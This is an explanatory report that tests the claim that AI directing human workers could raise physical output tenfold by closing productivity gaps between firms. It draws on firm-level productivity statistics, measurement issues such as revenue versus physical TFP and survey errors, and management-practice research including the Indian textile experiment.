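# How much output could AI unlock by closing productivity gaps between firms?

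## What is the claim, and what do its terms mean?

Firms that make the same product in the same country often differ widely in how much they produce with the same amount of labour and machinery. Economists call this spread productivity dispersion, and call the firms near the top frontier firms. Some writers on artificial intelligence argue that if AI could bring ordinary workers and firms up to the level of the best, the world could make far more goods with the people it already has, before robots replace human physical labour. In *The Industrial Explosion*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) estimate that human workers under AI direction could raise physical output about tenfold.

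That text, from May 2025, is vague about timing and says the change could in principle happen "quite quickly". *The industrial explosion* (2025), the version on the forum LessWrong dated 26 June, is more definite, and its summary puts the tenfold rise "within a few years".

The idea predates the estimate. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2023, the researcher Carl Shulman described an AI coaching an untrained worker through each physical motion using a smartphone and a headset. He noted that mean income worldwide is around $10,000 a year, while skilled workers in rich countries can earn more than $100,000. Raising typical workers towards rich-country productivity might therefore increase output by a factor of five or ten, on what he called a naive view that ignores the time needed to build new tools for them. Shulman compared countries, whereas Davidson and Hadshar's arithmetic starts from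 gaps between workers and between firms.

### The arithmetic behind tenfold

AI-directed labour means human workers carrying out physical work under plans and instructions from AI. Davidson and Hadshar treat it as the first stage of a longer process, which continues with factories where robots build more robots and ends with nanotechnology, machinery on the scale of atoms. Davidson and MacAskill kept it as the first stage in their January 2026 podcast conversation, *When will AI transform the physical world?* It comes early because it requires advances in AI's cognitive abilities but not better robots. Davidson and Hadshar have in mind a world where those advances have made human office work largely useless, so their estimate concerns much more than giving today's chatbots to factory staff.

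They propose three ways for AI to raise output. Workers could wear sensors, such as phones with cameras and microphones, and get specific advice from AI in real time. AI could also use the data from all those sensors to work out how to redesign the production process across a factory or a whole industry. Finally, AI could coordinate many people on a complicated project by tracking everyone's progress and changing the plan when something goes wrong. For example, if a concrete delivery to a building site is late, AI might send the electricians to another floor within minutes.

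The tenfold figure is a product of three factors.

Better individual workers contribute about 2x. Davidson and Hadshar take the range of US labourers' wages, $13 to $26 an hour, as one sign of how far workers differ. They also cite studies of output within single firms, where workers three standard deviations above the mean (roughly the top one in 700, if performance follows a bell curve) produce 1.5 to 2 times the mean output.

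Davidson and Hadshar estimate that better-run organisations contribute about 3x. They take the spread of firm productivity from three papers and calculate that a rise of two standard deviations would multiply productivity by 1.7 to 3.7. They stop at two standard deviations for firms because some of what makes a top firm productive, such as the quality of its equipment, would improve much more slowly without advanced robotics.

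The last factor, another 2x, comes from office workers moving into manual work, in factories and on building sites, after AI takes over their jobs. Unlike the other two factors, this one doesn't raise the amount each manual worker produces in an hour. If an accountant becomes a bricklayer, more bricks get laid because there are more bricklayers. Output per person still rises across the whole workforce, because AI now does the accounts.

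The factors multiply to 12, which Davidson and Hadshar give as "about 10X". They also say the figure could be higher, because AI might push people past the level of today's best workers.

They call the piece "a rough research note", shared to get feedback, and say they have reduced confidence in its methods and conclusions. In practice, how quickly firms adopt AI direction will depend on "human adaptability, regulation and other human factors". They do not argue that the change would be good, since constant direction might take away some of workers' freedom. In an appendix on how fast robots could multiply, they use a factor of two to four instead of the full sixfold gain from better workers and better firms, because new factories are hard to build quickly.

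### Productivity and output in two bakeries

Davidson and Hadshar don't specify which kind of productivity they mean, and economists use two main measures. Labour productivity is output per hour worked (or per worker). Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of all measured inputs combined: labour, capital such as machines and buildings, and materials.

Two bakeries, A and B, have the same ovens and staff. Bakery B loads its ovens in a better order and wastes less time between batches, so it bakes 50% more loaves than Bakery A.

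| Per day | Bakery A | Bakery B |
|---|---|---|
| Loaves baked and sold | 400 | 600 |
| Hours worked | 40 | 40 |
| Gross output, at $4 a loaf | $1,600 | $2,400 |
| Flour, energy and other bought-in inputs, at $1.50 a loaf | $600 | $900 |
| Value added | $1,000 | $1,500 |
| Cost of labour, at $20 an hour | $800 | $800 |
| Cost of ovens and premises | $200 | $200 |

Labour productivity is 10 loaves an hour in Bakery A and 15 in Bakery B, a ratio of 1.5.

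The table also contains two measures of output in money. Gross output is the total value of what a business produces. Value added is gross output minus the cost of bought-in materials and services, and it pays for the labour and capital inside the business. Adding up gross output across firms counts some products twice. Flour, for example, is counted once when the miller sells it and again in the price of the bread. Value added avoids this, and its sum across all industries equals gross domestic product, as the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) explains.

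The choice between value added and gross output changes the size of the TFP gap between the two bakeries. With value added, the inputs are labour and capital, which cost $1,000 a day at both bakeries, and Bakery B's TFP is 1.5 times Bakery A's. With gross output, materials also count as inputs. Bakery B then makes $2,400 of bread from $1,900 of inputs, Bakery A makes $1,600 from $1,600, and the ratio falls to about 1.26. Both figures are correct, because Bakery B gets 50% more from its people and ovens but uses 50% more flour to do it.

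Firms with different equipment can have the same TFP but different labour productivity. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) illustrates this in *What's the difference between Labor Productivity and Total Factor Productivity?* with three firms that dig trenches. Alice's ten workers dig a mile a day by hand. Bob's two workers dig the same distance with an excavator that costs as much as eight more employees. Bob's labour productivity is five times Alice's, but their TFP is equal because their inputs cost the same in total. Carlos, with two workers and the same excavator as Bob, digs a mile and a half. His TFP is higher, perhaps because of better scheduling, better training or more skill at the controls. Advice from an AI might help Bob dig as much as Carlos, but it would not provide the excavator that Alice lacks.

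The tenfold claim is about "physical output", which is closer to the number of loaves baked than to the money they sell for. If bakeries made ten times as much bread, its price would fall, so the value of bread sales would rise less than tenfold.

### Percentiles and logarithms

Economists describe productivity dispersion in an industry by ranking its firms or plants from least to most productive. The plant at the 90th percentile is more productive than 90 percent of the others, and the plant at the 10th percentile is more productive than only 10 percent. The statement that "the best firms are twice as productive" means little unless it is clear which firms count as the best and which firms they are being compared with.

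Economists usually work with the logarithm of productivity, because the difference between two firms' logarithms gives the ratio of their productivity. The natural logarithm of Bakery B's 15 loaves an hour is 2.708 and that of Bakery A's 10 loaves is 2.303. The difference is 0.405, and raising e (about 2.718) to the power 0.405 gives the ratio, 1.5. BLS publishes its dispersion figures in this form, and one standard measure is the gap between the 75th and 25th percentiles. This makes industries comparable, since a gap of 0.405 means the same ratio among bakeries as among cement works. Gaps can also be added. If a third bakery were 1.5 times as productive as Bakery B, its gap with Bakery A would be 0.405 plus 0.405, or 0.81, which corresponds to a ratio of 2.25.

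The economist Syverson reports that within narrowly defined US manufacturing industries, the average gap in the logarithm of TFP between the 90th and 10th percentile plants was 0.651. That corresponds to a TFP ratio of 1.92, so the 90th percentile plant makes almost twice as much from the same measured inputs.

Catch-up is the movement of a less productive firm towards the level of the frontier firms. The gain depends heavily on which percentile the firm starts from and which one it reaches. A plant that rose from the 10th percentile to the 90th would nearly double its output. If the spread is symmetrical in logarithms, a plant in the middle of the ranking has half as far to go, a log gap of about 0.33, and would gain about 40 percent. Davidson and Hadshar set a higher target of two standard deviations above the mean, which is about the 98th percentile if the logarithms follow a bell curve.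 On that assumption, Syverson's figure implies a gain of about 1.7x for a typical plant, which matches the low end of their range for firms.

### A one-time gain and faster growth

Davidson and Hadshar classify their estimate as a "one-time gain". Suppose Bakery A copies everything Bakery B does and goes from 400 loaves a day to 600 within a year. Its output grows by 50 percent that year. The next year it has nothing left to copy, so growth returns to its earlier rate, but the bakery keeps the extra 200 loaves a day permanently.

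Faster growth is different from a one-time gain in output, and even a small increase in the growth rate eventually adds more than a large one-time gain. One forecast in the survey *forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) includes both. It assumes that AI makes cognitive workers 30 percent more productive on average and that they account for about 60 percent of the wage bill. Together these assumptions give a one-time rise in output of 18 percent, spread over ten years. The forecast then adds one percentage point to annual growth, which would take about seventeen years to raise output by as much and would keep raising it afterwards.

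BLS puts the long-run growth of US labour productivity at 2.1 percent a year. At that rate, a tenfold rise takes about 110 years. Achieving it in five years would require growth of 58 percent a year. If the gain is one-time, growth would then return to roughly the old rate, from a much higher base. Davidson and Hadshar expect the gain to reach a limit because "humans can only work so efficiently".

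The growth they expect to follow has no such early ceiling. Robots that build robots add to the workforce that builds the next ones, so growth compounds. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, estimates how fast this growth could be, using US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Binder finds that a fully automated economy with 2017 production methods could double its physical output roughly every year. The first doubling from today would take several years, since the robots and automated factories do not yet exist. An economy that doubles every year passes a tenfold rise in its fourth year and a hundredfold rise in its seventh. Binder's argument concerns machines that replace workers, so the tenfold claim, which concerns people who work better, depends on separate evidence.

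### Three questions inside one claim

The claim that "AI could raise output tenfold within a few years by bringing everyone up to the level of the best" combines three questions that need separate answers.

The size of the productivity gap between firms depends on the kind of productivity measured, the percentiles compared, and whether the difference in the data reflects a real difference in what firms can do.

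How much of the gap AI could close depends on why Bakery A lags. Bakery B may track every batch, set targets and reward good work. Economists call such habits structured management practices, and surveys can score them. An AI adviser might teach them to Bakery A. But Bakery A's ovens may sit unused every afternoon because it has too few customers. Its capacity utilisation, meaning actual output as a share of what the existing plant could sustain, is then low, and coaching the bakers won't raise it. Or a bank may keep lending to Bakery A because the owner is a friend, while Bakery B cannot get a loan for another oven. This is misallocation, which means that labour and capital are in firms where they add less than they would elsewhere. Fixing it requires moving them to firms where they would add more.

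Even a method that works takes time to spread, because owners have to hear of it, believe in it, pay for it and retrain their staff. Economists call the time between when a method becomes available and when it is widely used the diffusion lag. "Within a few years" is a claim about how long that lag will be, which the factors of 2x, 3x and 2x don't measure.

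## How large are the gaps between firms, and how much of them is real?

Syverson's ratio of 1.92 between the 90th and 10th percentile plants is an average across US manufacturing industries, which vary a good deal. The log gap has a standard deviation of 0.173 across industries, so the ratio is about 2.3 in an industry one standard deviation above the average and about 1.6 in an industry one standard deviation below it. Gaps appear to be much wider in some poorer countries. Hsieh and Klenow found average ratios above 5 in China and India.

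The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2024) and the Census Bureau jointly publish official data on productivity gaps between plants in 86 US manufacturing industries, covering 1987 to 2021. In 2021, the average gap between the 75th and 25th percentile plants was 0.95 in log output per hour, meaning the 75th percentile plant produced about 2.6 times as much per hour as the 25th. The average gap in log TFP was 0.53, a ratio of about 1.7.

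The table gives the ratio of the 75th percentile plant to the 25th in 2021. Each column has its own ranking of industries.

| Industry, by size of gap | Output per hour | TFP |
|---|---|---|
| 10th widest of 86 | 4.1 | 2.1 |
| 20th widest | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Average | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| 20th narrowest | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 10th narrowest | 1.8 | 1.4 |

These figures give a workshop with ten employees the same weight as a factory with a thousand. Weighting each plant by the inputs it uses reduces the average log TFP gap only to 0.49, a ratio of 1.6, so tiny businesses are not the main reason for the spread.

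An interquartile ratio of 1.7 is a wider spread than Syverson's 1.92, which compares the 90th and 10th percentiles. If log productivity follows a bell curve, an interquartile ratio of 1.7 corresponds to a ratio of about 2.7 between those percentiles. One likely reason for the wider spread is that the official statistics use broader industries. Syverson's classification is about as fine as the Census Bureau's in 2002, which split manufacturing into 473 industries. The gap has also grown since 1987, when the average interquartile ratio for TFP was 1.6.

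Broad industry categories group unlike products. The official beverage industry includes soft drinks, bottled water, ice, beer, wine and spirits, and no adviser could give a distillery the output of a bottling plant. The industry's interquartile ratio for TFP was 3.3 in 2000 and 1.8 in 2021, though the Bureau of Labor Statistics warns that some short-run movement in its figures may come from changes in which plants are in the survey. Among makers of vehicle bodies and trailers, the ratio was 1.3 in 2021 and never rose much above 1.5 in the whole period, so a typical trailer maker has much less to gain from copying its better rivals.

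Output per hour varies about as much between shops as between factories. *Productivity Dispersion and Structural Change in Retail Trade* (Smith, Blackwood and colleagues, 2024) found that in an average US retail industry, the store at the 75th percentile sold about 2.5 times as much per hour of work as the store at the 25th. The ratio was above 4.4 in online and mail-order selling in 2017. Most of the variation across stores is between firms, and only 12 percent is between stores of the same firm. Chain stores are more productive on average, but independent shops made up over half of the most productive fifth of stores in 2017.

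Part of the retail gap is an artefact, because statisticians estimate each store's hours by multiplying its number of employees by the average hours per employee in its industry. A store with two half-time assistants then looks half as productive as a store with one full-time assistant and the same sales. The retail census also doesn't collect data on capital, so the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Dispersion Statistics on Productivity in the Retail Trade Sector* (2025) covers sales per hour but not total factor productivity.

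Weighting stores by size also changes the trend. In *National Chains and Trends in Retail Productivity Dispersion* (2025), Smith, Blackwood and colleagues found that the productivity gap between stores at the bottom and in the middle widened from 1987 to 2017. When they weighted stores by employment, the spread in the middle of the ranking started smaller and then narrowed. They link this to the growth of chains, whose stores have similar productivity.

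### Why the gap in output per hour is wider

As with the trench diggers Alice and Bob, more machinery can raise output per hour without raising TFP. So can bought-in materials. A furniture factory that buys its boards ready cut needs fewer hours per table than one that saws its own, but TFP counts the boards as an input.

If doubling all inputs doubles output, the relationship is simple to write down:

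log output per hour = log TFP + *a* × log capital per hour + *b* × log materials per hour

Here *a* and *b* are the shares of capital and materials in total cost. Suppose capital accounts for 20 percent of cost and materials for 50 percent. A factory that uses twice as much of both per hour of work as a rival with the same TFP produces about 1.6 times as much per hour.

The distinction between TFP and output per hour matters for Davidson and Hadshar's factor of about 3x for better-run organisations. They get this factor by moving a firm up two standard deviations in productivity. If the logarithm of productivity follows a bell curve, the official 2021 figures imply that this move multiplies TFP by 2.2 and output per hour by 4.1. Their 3x falls between the two. A plant would usually need more machinery and materials per worker, as well as better methods, to get the full 4.1x.

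### How long the gaps last

A bad year can put a good plant near the bottom of its industry. Economists check for this by estimating how much of a plant's TFP advantage carries over to the next year, and Syverson reports a coefficient of roughly 0.6 to 0.8. At that rate, a plant 50 percent more productive than its industry's average would be 28 to 38 percent more productive than average a year later.

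The gap in a single year includes temporary differences, from causes such as a lost order or a broken machine, that would shrink without AI. If the gap kept fading at the same rate every year, between 8 and 33 percent of the original log gap would remain after five years. The true figure is probably higher, because random errors in the data make productivity look less persistent than it is, and because some plants have lasting advantages that a single yearly coefficient does not capture.

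### Revenue and physical output

Most business surveys record revenue, not the number of items sold. Economists adjust revenue for average price changes in the industry, but they usually can't see individual firms' prices. If Bakery A sells 400 loaves at $4 and Bakery B, with the same staff and ovens, sells 600 at $3.20, B bakes 1.5 times as much bread as A but has only 1.2 times the revenue.

Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, studied industries where they could observe prices and quantities separately, and found that plants with higher physical productivity charged lower prices. Measuring productivity by revenue therefore tends to understate differences in physical efficiency.

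Measuring TFP in revenue terms can greatly understate the gaps in physical productivity between plants. White, Reiter and Petrin (2016), in *Imputation in U.S. Manufacturing Data and Its Implications for Productivity Dispersion*, report both measures for plants making boxes and plants making ice. Among box plants in 2002, the interquartile ratio was 1.17 for TFP in revenue terms and 1.90 in physical terms. Among ice plants, the ratios were 1.48 and 1.67. Two products are too few to give a general correction.

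Market power can create an apparent productivity gap between equally efficient firms. Suppose Bakery A is the only bakery in its town and charges $5 a loaf. Its revenue rises from $1,600 to $2,000, so it looks 25 percent more productive without baking any more bread. Across a whole industry, market power widens the measured gap if the most efficient firms have the most pricing power, and narrows it if inefficient firms do. In the White paper's data, the 75th percentile box plant charged 1.86 times as much as the 25th, though some of that difference may reflect better or more specialised boxes.

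Hsieh and Klenow instead use gaps in revenue TFP to measure obstacles such as unequal access to credit. In their model, an efficient firm that faces no obstacles expands and lowers its price until a dollar of inputs earns the same revenue there as in any other firm in the industry. Revenue TFP would then be equal across the industry, even if physical productivity differed. Advice on how to run a production line wouldn't remove a gap caused by these obstacles.

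Foster, Grim and colleagues (2017), in *Macro and Micro Dynamics of Productivity*, give reasons to doubt that reading. They calculated revenue productivity for US manufacturing plants with an alternative method that, under Hsieh and Klenow's own assumptions, reflects efficiency and demand but not obstacles. This measure was highly correlated with ordinary revenue TFP, had a similar spread, and predicted equally well which plants would grow and survive. That would be hard to explain if ordinary revenue TFP reflected only obstacles. However, the alternative measure combines the effects of better methods and stronger demand, so it doesn't show how much of the gap a plant could close by changing its methods.

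### Product quality

Sometimes a higher price reflects a better product. A bakery that ferments its dough for a day sells fewer loaves per hour of work than a bakery making sliced white bread, but it may be just as well run. Counting loaves would exaggerate the gap between them, and revenue would be the better measure. Syverson accepts revenue as a measure where prices fully reflect quality, but sees a problem where they reflect market power.

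In *Measuring Productivity* (2019), the economists Atkin, Khandelwal and Osman got around this by setting up a workshop where small Egyptian rug-weaving firms all made the same flat rug, with the same materials and type of loom. The firms' usual rug output per unit of input was a poor guide to how they did in the workshop, because they normally made rugs of different designs. The two measures agreed much better after the economists adjusted for design.

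Differences in design had thus distorted the ordinary comparison of physical output. But the firms also differed substantially in the quality they could achieve with given inputs, which a count of rugs leaves out. Real differences in skill remained after the products were made comparable. Hand-woven rugs are very different from cement or electronics, so the result is better evidence about the method of measurement than about the size of gaps in other industries.

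### Skilled workers and newer machines

A standard TFP calculation may treat an hour from a trainee and an hour from a master baker as the same input. If the best firms employ the best workers, some of their measured advantage comes from staff skill rather than good organisation. Fox and Smeets (2011), in *Does Input Quality Drive Measured Differences in Firm Productivity?*, tested this with Danish records that follow individual workers for 21 years. In eight industries, from furniture and food to hotels and accounting, they matched each firm's output with its employees' schooling, experience and time in the job.

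Before any adjustment, the 90th percentile firm had 3.27 times the TFP of the 10th. This ratio is higher than Syverson's partly because Fox and Smeets use value added, which makes gaps look wider, as it did with the two bakeries. Adjusting for the workers' characteristics and the firm's total wage bill reduced the ratio to 2.68, a fall of 18 percent. The adjustment made about twice as much difference in services and publishing as in manufacturing.

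Differences in worker quality therefore explain part of the gap between firms, but most of the gap remains after correcting for them. The part they explain could be counted twice in the tenfold estimate, because Davidson and Hadshar already include a separate factor of 2x for better individual workers. Fox and Smeets suggest that the rest comes from things that are hard to buy, such as competent management, business strategy or a legally protected advantage like a patent. An AI adviser might supply the first two, but not the legal protection.

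Machines raise a similar problem. Surveys usually record capital at book value, meaning what the firm paid minus depreciation. Two ovens can have the same book value even though one is a newer model that bakes faster. The extra bread then counts as higher TFP, so a difference in ovens looks like a difference in know-how. An old oven may also still work well after depreciation has reduced its book value to almost nothing. The bakery then seems to use very little capital and looks more productive than it is.

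Fox and Smeets point out that the value of capital can mislead when it doesn't reflect how much technology has improved. They broke down only the labour input, so their 18 percent does not include the effect of newer equipment. They also mention capital that firms own but don't use. Bakery A's idle ovens would still count in full as an input, which would lower its TFP and widen the measured gap.

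### Missing and mistaken survey answers

In the US censuses of manufactures, 79 percent of plants in 2002 and 73 percent in 2007 had at least one missing or faulty item that the Census Bureau had to fill in before anyone could calculate the plant's TFP. These shares exclude about 100,000 very small plants that supplied almost no data themselves.

The Bureau mostly fills the blanks with industry averages. If a plant with 50 workers leaves out its sales, the Bureau may multiply 50 by the industry's average sales per worker. These plants therefore look typical of their industry. White and colleagues found that, in the median industry in 2002, the ratio of materials costs to sales varied about a fifth as much among plants with filled-in figures as among plants that had answered.

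White and colleagues tried a method that keeps more of the variation between plants. They used a computer to sort plants into groups with similar employment, wages and other characteristics, then filled each blank with the answer of a plant drawn at random from the same group. Averaged over 100 repetitions, the interquartile gap in log TFP was wider by 0.16 in 2002 and 0.12 in 2007, which raises the ratio of the 75th-percentile plant's productivity to the 25th's by 18 and 13 percent. The method may overcorrect a little, because when they tested it on concrete plants by replacing real answers as well as missing ones, the spread was about 7 percent too wide.

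Mistakes in plants' survey answers can make the gap look far wider. The US form asks for money in thousands of dollars, so a manager who answers in dollars will report sales a thousand times too high. Rotemberg and White (2021), in *Plant-to-Table(s and Figures)*, compared the original answers with the cleaned data that researchers normally use. For about 80 percent of plants, the Census Bureau had changed or filled in at least one of the figures needed to calculate TFP.

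Cleaning halved the standard deviation of log revenue TFP and reduced the interquartile gap by almost as much. Because the gap is in logarithms, a ratio of about 2.9 in the original answers would fall to 1.7 after cleaning. Rotemberg and White don't know which version is closer to the truth. Some extreme answers are obvious errors, but others are correct. When researchers drop the most extreme plants, as many do, they are about twice as likely to throw out figures that a Census analyst had checked.

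This makes comparisons between countries especially uncertain. India's statistical office does not clean its factory survey centrally, so the Indian answers are nearly raw while the US ones are heavily edited. Hsieh and Klenow dropped extreme plants in each country, which removes the worst errors but does not fully correct for the difference in cleaning. That difference may explain some of the gap between the ratio of 1.92 in the United States and the ratio above 5 in India.

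The problem also affects the official US figures for 2021, which draw on the Annual Survey of Manufactures. *Manufacturing Dispersion* (Kim, Rotemberg and White, 2025) found misreporting in that survey too, and showed that estimates of the gaps between plants change "dramatically" with the method used to clean the data. The published ratio of 1.7 has no margin of error, and the disagreement between methods suggests that the margin should be wide.

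Errors are still unlikely to account for the whole gap. Syverson describes it as a robust finding, across countries and periods, that more productive businesses are more likely to survive, and a reporting error would not put a factory out of business. White and colleagues replaced the filled-in values with their own and found that plants with higher productivity, in both physical and revenue terms, were still less likely to close. Survival is weaker evidence about the cause of the gap, because a plant may outlast its rivals thanks to better managers, newer machines or more loyal customers.

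## How much of the gap is due to management?

Management is one of the few suspected causes of the productivity gap that economists have measured in thousands of firms and changed in experiments. It also seems to be the cause AI advice is most likely to affect, so it bears on Davidson and Hadshar's factor of about 3x for better-run organisations. Surveys link management to between a fifth and a third of the gap. When outsiders taught better practices to firms in India and Italy, productivity rose by about 15 percent in the first year.

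### How surveys score management

The World Management Survey covers more than 12,000 firms in 35 countries. Bloom, Lemos and colleagues describe its method in *Management and Productivity in the Private Sector*. An interviewer phones a plant manager, asks about 18 practices and scores each one from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). The practices cover how the firm monitors its work, sets targets, and hires, rewards and promotes people.

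Interviewers ask open questions, such as "Could you please tell me about how you monitor your production process?", because a manager could answer a yes-or-no question with a flattering yes. The managers don't know that the interviewers are scoring them, and the interviewers know nothing beforehand about the firm's results. The United States has the highest average score, followed by Japan, Germany and Sweden.

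The US Census Bureau instead uses a written form that plants are legally required to return. *What Drives Differences in Management Practices?* (Bloom, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2019) analysed the answers of about 35,000 manufacturing plants in each of two years, 2010 and 2015. Sixteen questions concern structured management practices. One is how often the plant tracks performance indicators, with answers from "never" to "hourly or more frequently". Another is how the plant promotes its managers. The lowest-scoring answer is mainly on things like tenure or family connections, and the highest-scoring is only on performance and ability.

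Each answer earns between 0 and 1, and a plant's score is the average across its sixteen answers. The mean score is 0.615. In 2010, 18 percent of plants scored at least 0.75, while 27 percent scored below 0.5. Many American factories therefore lack practices that are routine at their competitors.

The economist Nicholas Bloom helped develop both surveys and worked on the Indian experiment described below. Much of the best evidence on management therefore comes from one group of researchers and is based on their preferred list of practices.

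### How much of the gap the scores account for

In the Census study, Bloom and colleagues estimated how much higher labour productivity tends to be in firms with higher management scores. They multiplied this estimate by the difference in score between the 90th and 10th percentile firms, then compared the result with the 90–10 gap in log labour productivity. Management accounted for about 22 percent of the gap. The same calculation gave 22 percent for research spending, 16 percent for the share of employees with a degree and 12 percent for spending on information technology.

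These shares overlap, because well-managed firms also tend to do more research and employ more graduates. Together the four factors account for 44 percent of the gap, and management's own contribution falls to about 15 percent.

Management alone accounts for 18 percent of the TFP gap. In Syverson's figures, productivity differs by 92 percent between the 90th and 10th percentile plants, and management's share corresponds to a difference of about 12 percent.

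Management explains only about 4 percent of the variance in labour productivity between firms. Share of variance is the usual statistical measure of how much one thing explains another, and the 22 percent is a different measure. Both figures are consistent with a correlation of roughly 0.2 between management scores and productivity. Well-managed firms are more productive on average, but there are many exceptions, so a firm's score is a poor guide to its individual productivity.

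Survey error makes the link between management and productivity look weaker than it is. Because of a mailing mistake in the first survey, two managers at each of about 500 plants filled in the form. Their answers often disagreed, and Bloom and colleagues estimate that 45 percent of the variation in scores is error. Correcting for this error roughly doubles the productivity difference associated with each extra point of management score. But true scores also vary less than recorded ones, so the share of the productivity gap that management accounts for would rise by less, from 22 percent to perhaps 29 percent.

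### Do good practices make good firms?

A successful firm can afford better managers, so higher productivity may cause some of the better management. The raw figures certainly exaggerate management's effect on productivity. Plants that score one standard deviation higher on management in the Census survey produce 26 percent more per worker. Among plants in the same industry with similar capital, materials, size and education, the difference is only about 4 percent. The World Management Survey gives almost the same figure.

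Bloom and colleagues also looked at plants whose management scores changed between 2010 and 2015. A rise of one standard deviation went with a productivity gain of about 1.4 percent. This probably understates the effect of management, because a plant's true score changes slowly while the survey error changes every time, so much of the recorded change is noise. It could also overstate the effect, because a new boss might bring in better practices and separately raise productivity by winning a large customer.

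Better-managed plants were more productive even when compared with plants in the same firm, which share an owner, a brand and a head office. Each standard deviation of better management was associated with about 1.3 percent higher productivity.

Plants within the same firm can be compared because their management practices vary a lot. After removing survey error, Bloom and colleagues found that about 40 percent of the variation in practices among plants in multi-plant firms is between plants of the same firm. The share is about 10 percent in firms with two plants and 65 percent in firms with 150 or more.

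Some of this variation may be sensible, since a large firm's plants often make different things in different places. When the economists controlled for industry and location, the share of variation within firms fell to 19 percent. The remainder is hard to explain if firms lag only because they don't know about better methods, since a company can study its own best plant at any time, yet its other plants often work differently. Bloom and colleagues also found signs that a firm needs at least three years to significantly change practices at a plant it has bought.

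Laws also affect management practices. In 2012 Michigan and Indiana banned agreements that required workers to join a union or pay it fees. Relative to plants in neighbouring states, plants there then linked pay, promotion and dismissal slightly more closely to performance. Their monitoring and targets did not change, and the estimated 1.6 percent rise in TFP was too small to distinguish from zero. So a plant may score low on incentives because its union won't accept stronger ones, even if its manager knows how to use them.

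Management know-how seems to spread when people change jobs. When a very large new plant opened in a county, management at the county's existing plants improved compared with plants in counties that had narrowly failed to attract it. The improvement occurred only in industries that often hire managers from the new plant's industry.

### Management as a kind of capital

Economists disagree about whether some management practices are generally better than others. Some see good practices as a kind of technology that helps most firms. Others hold the design view, that each firm already has the practices that suit its circumstances. For example, promotion by seniority looks outdated in a management survey, but it may stop employees from spending time lobbying their boss.

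Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen (2016), in *Management as a Technology?*, compared the two views using World Management Survey data on more than 11,000 firms in 34 countries. In their model, management is an input alongside labour and physical capital:

log value added = log *A* + *α* × log capital + *β* × log labour + *c* × log management

Here *A* is whatever efficiency remains after counting management. A firm starts life with some stock of management and can add to it, for instance by hiring consultants or a better chief executive. Each year it also loses a fraction of the stock:

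management this year = (1 − *δ*) × management last year + new investment

The technology view fits the data better overall. Firms with higher management scores are more productive and more likely to survive, and average scores are higher where competition is stronger. The data also give the design view some support, especially when monitoring is separated from incentives.

The model fits best when management costs more to adjust than machines and buildings and wears out faster (a higher *δ*). If so, a badly run firm may know what it should do but change slowly because changing fast costs too much. It must also keep spending to maintain its gains.

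Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen estimate that management accounts for about 30 percent of TFP gaps, both between countries and between firms within a country. In their summary of the World Management Survey research, Bloom and colleagues attribute an average of a quarter of the gap between the United States and other countries to management. If a country has half the TFP of the United States and management accounts for 30 percent of the log gap, raising its management to the American level would increase its TFP by about 23 percent, to 62 percent of the US level.

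These shares come from a model, so they depend on its assumption that management raises output in much the same way everywhere. Experiments avoid that problem because researchers change the practices directly.

### An experiment in Indian weaving firms

The best-known experiment took place near Mumbai between 2008 and 2010, in firms that weave cotton cloth for suits, shirts and furnishings. To recruit firms, an international consultancy offered free help to 66 with 100 to 1,000 employees, but only 17 accepted (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2011, *Does Management Matter?*). Most of those that refused thought they didn't need help, or that it would take too much of their senior managers' time, about a day a week.

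The 17 firms were large by Indian standards, with about 270 employees on average, and all were family-owned and family-run. Their management scores were close to the average for Indian manufacturing. The researchers randomly assigned 11 firms to the treatment group and 6 to the control group. The experiment covered 14 plants in the treatment group and 6 in the control group. Eight other plants at the same firms got no consulting.

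Consultants spent a month at all 20 plants, studying how each one worked and recommending changes. They then spent four more months at the treatment plants, helping managers make those changes. Managers at the control plants had to act on the advice largely by themselves.

The consultants focused on 38 practices that are standard in factories in the United States, Europe and Japan, including regular machine maintenance, daily meetings about efficiency, records of yarn stocks and bonuses for good performance. The plants already collected a lot of information but rarely used it. For example, 93 percent of the treatment plants recorded defects in their cloth, but none had a standard system for analysing and acting on these records.

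The treatment plants, which received hands-on help, increased the share of the 38 practices they used by 38 percentage points, compared with 12 points in the control plants, which received only a diagnosis and written advice. More than 100 other plants in the area made no change on average, so the advice alone had some effect. Innovation Growth Lab notes in its record of the trial that plants with only the diagnosis typically did not adopt the more complex practices, such as daily quality meetings or clearly defined roles. An AI that diagnoses a firm's problems but leaves the changes to its managers would be closer to what the control plants received.

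The published version of *Does Management Matter?* by Bloom, Eifert and colleagues reports that productivity at the treated plants rose by 17 percent in the first year, relative to the control plants. (The 2011 working paper estimated 11 percent.) Output rose by 9 percent because the treated plants scrapped less cloth and their looms broke down less often. They also used about 6 percent fewer inputs, since they held less yarn in stock and needed fewer workers to mend faulty cloth. Defects fell by about a third, and annual profits rose by an estimated $325,000 per plant. The consulting would have cost about $250,000 at commercial rates, so it could have paid for itself within a year.

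The researchers think the owners had not made these profitable changes before mainly because they lacked information. Some owners had never heard of practices such as standard operating procedures. Others knew of them but did not believe they would increase profits. Many said their quality was as good as that of other local firms, so they saw no need for quality control.

Competition didn't force badly managed firms to learn, because better-managed firms could not easily expand and take their customers. Family members held all the directorships, and the time they had for management limited how far a firm could grow. After the experiment, owners knew more about what was happening in their plants and felt able to delegate more decisions to plant managers.

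The estimate of 17 percent is imprecise because it comes from only 17 firms, although the researchers used statistical tests designed for small samples. The firms had also volunteered, so the effect might differ for the 49 that refused.

Even taken at face value, the gain is small compared with the productivity differences between Indian plants. Hsieh and Klenow found that plants at the 90th percentile were more than 5 times as productive as those at the 10th. That is a log gap of over 1.6, and a 17 percent rise closes less than a tenth of it. But the treatment plants still used only about 60 percent of the practices. If log TFP rose in proportion to the practices adopted, a plant that went from the original quarter of the practices to all 38 would become about 1.6 times as productive. This estimate is probably too high, because plants first took up the practices that were easiest or promised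 the quickest return, and it is still just below Davidson and Hadshar's range for firms, 1.7 to 3.7.

### Which practices lasted

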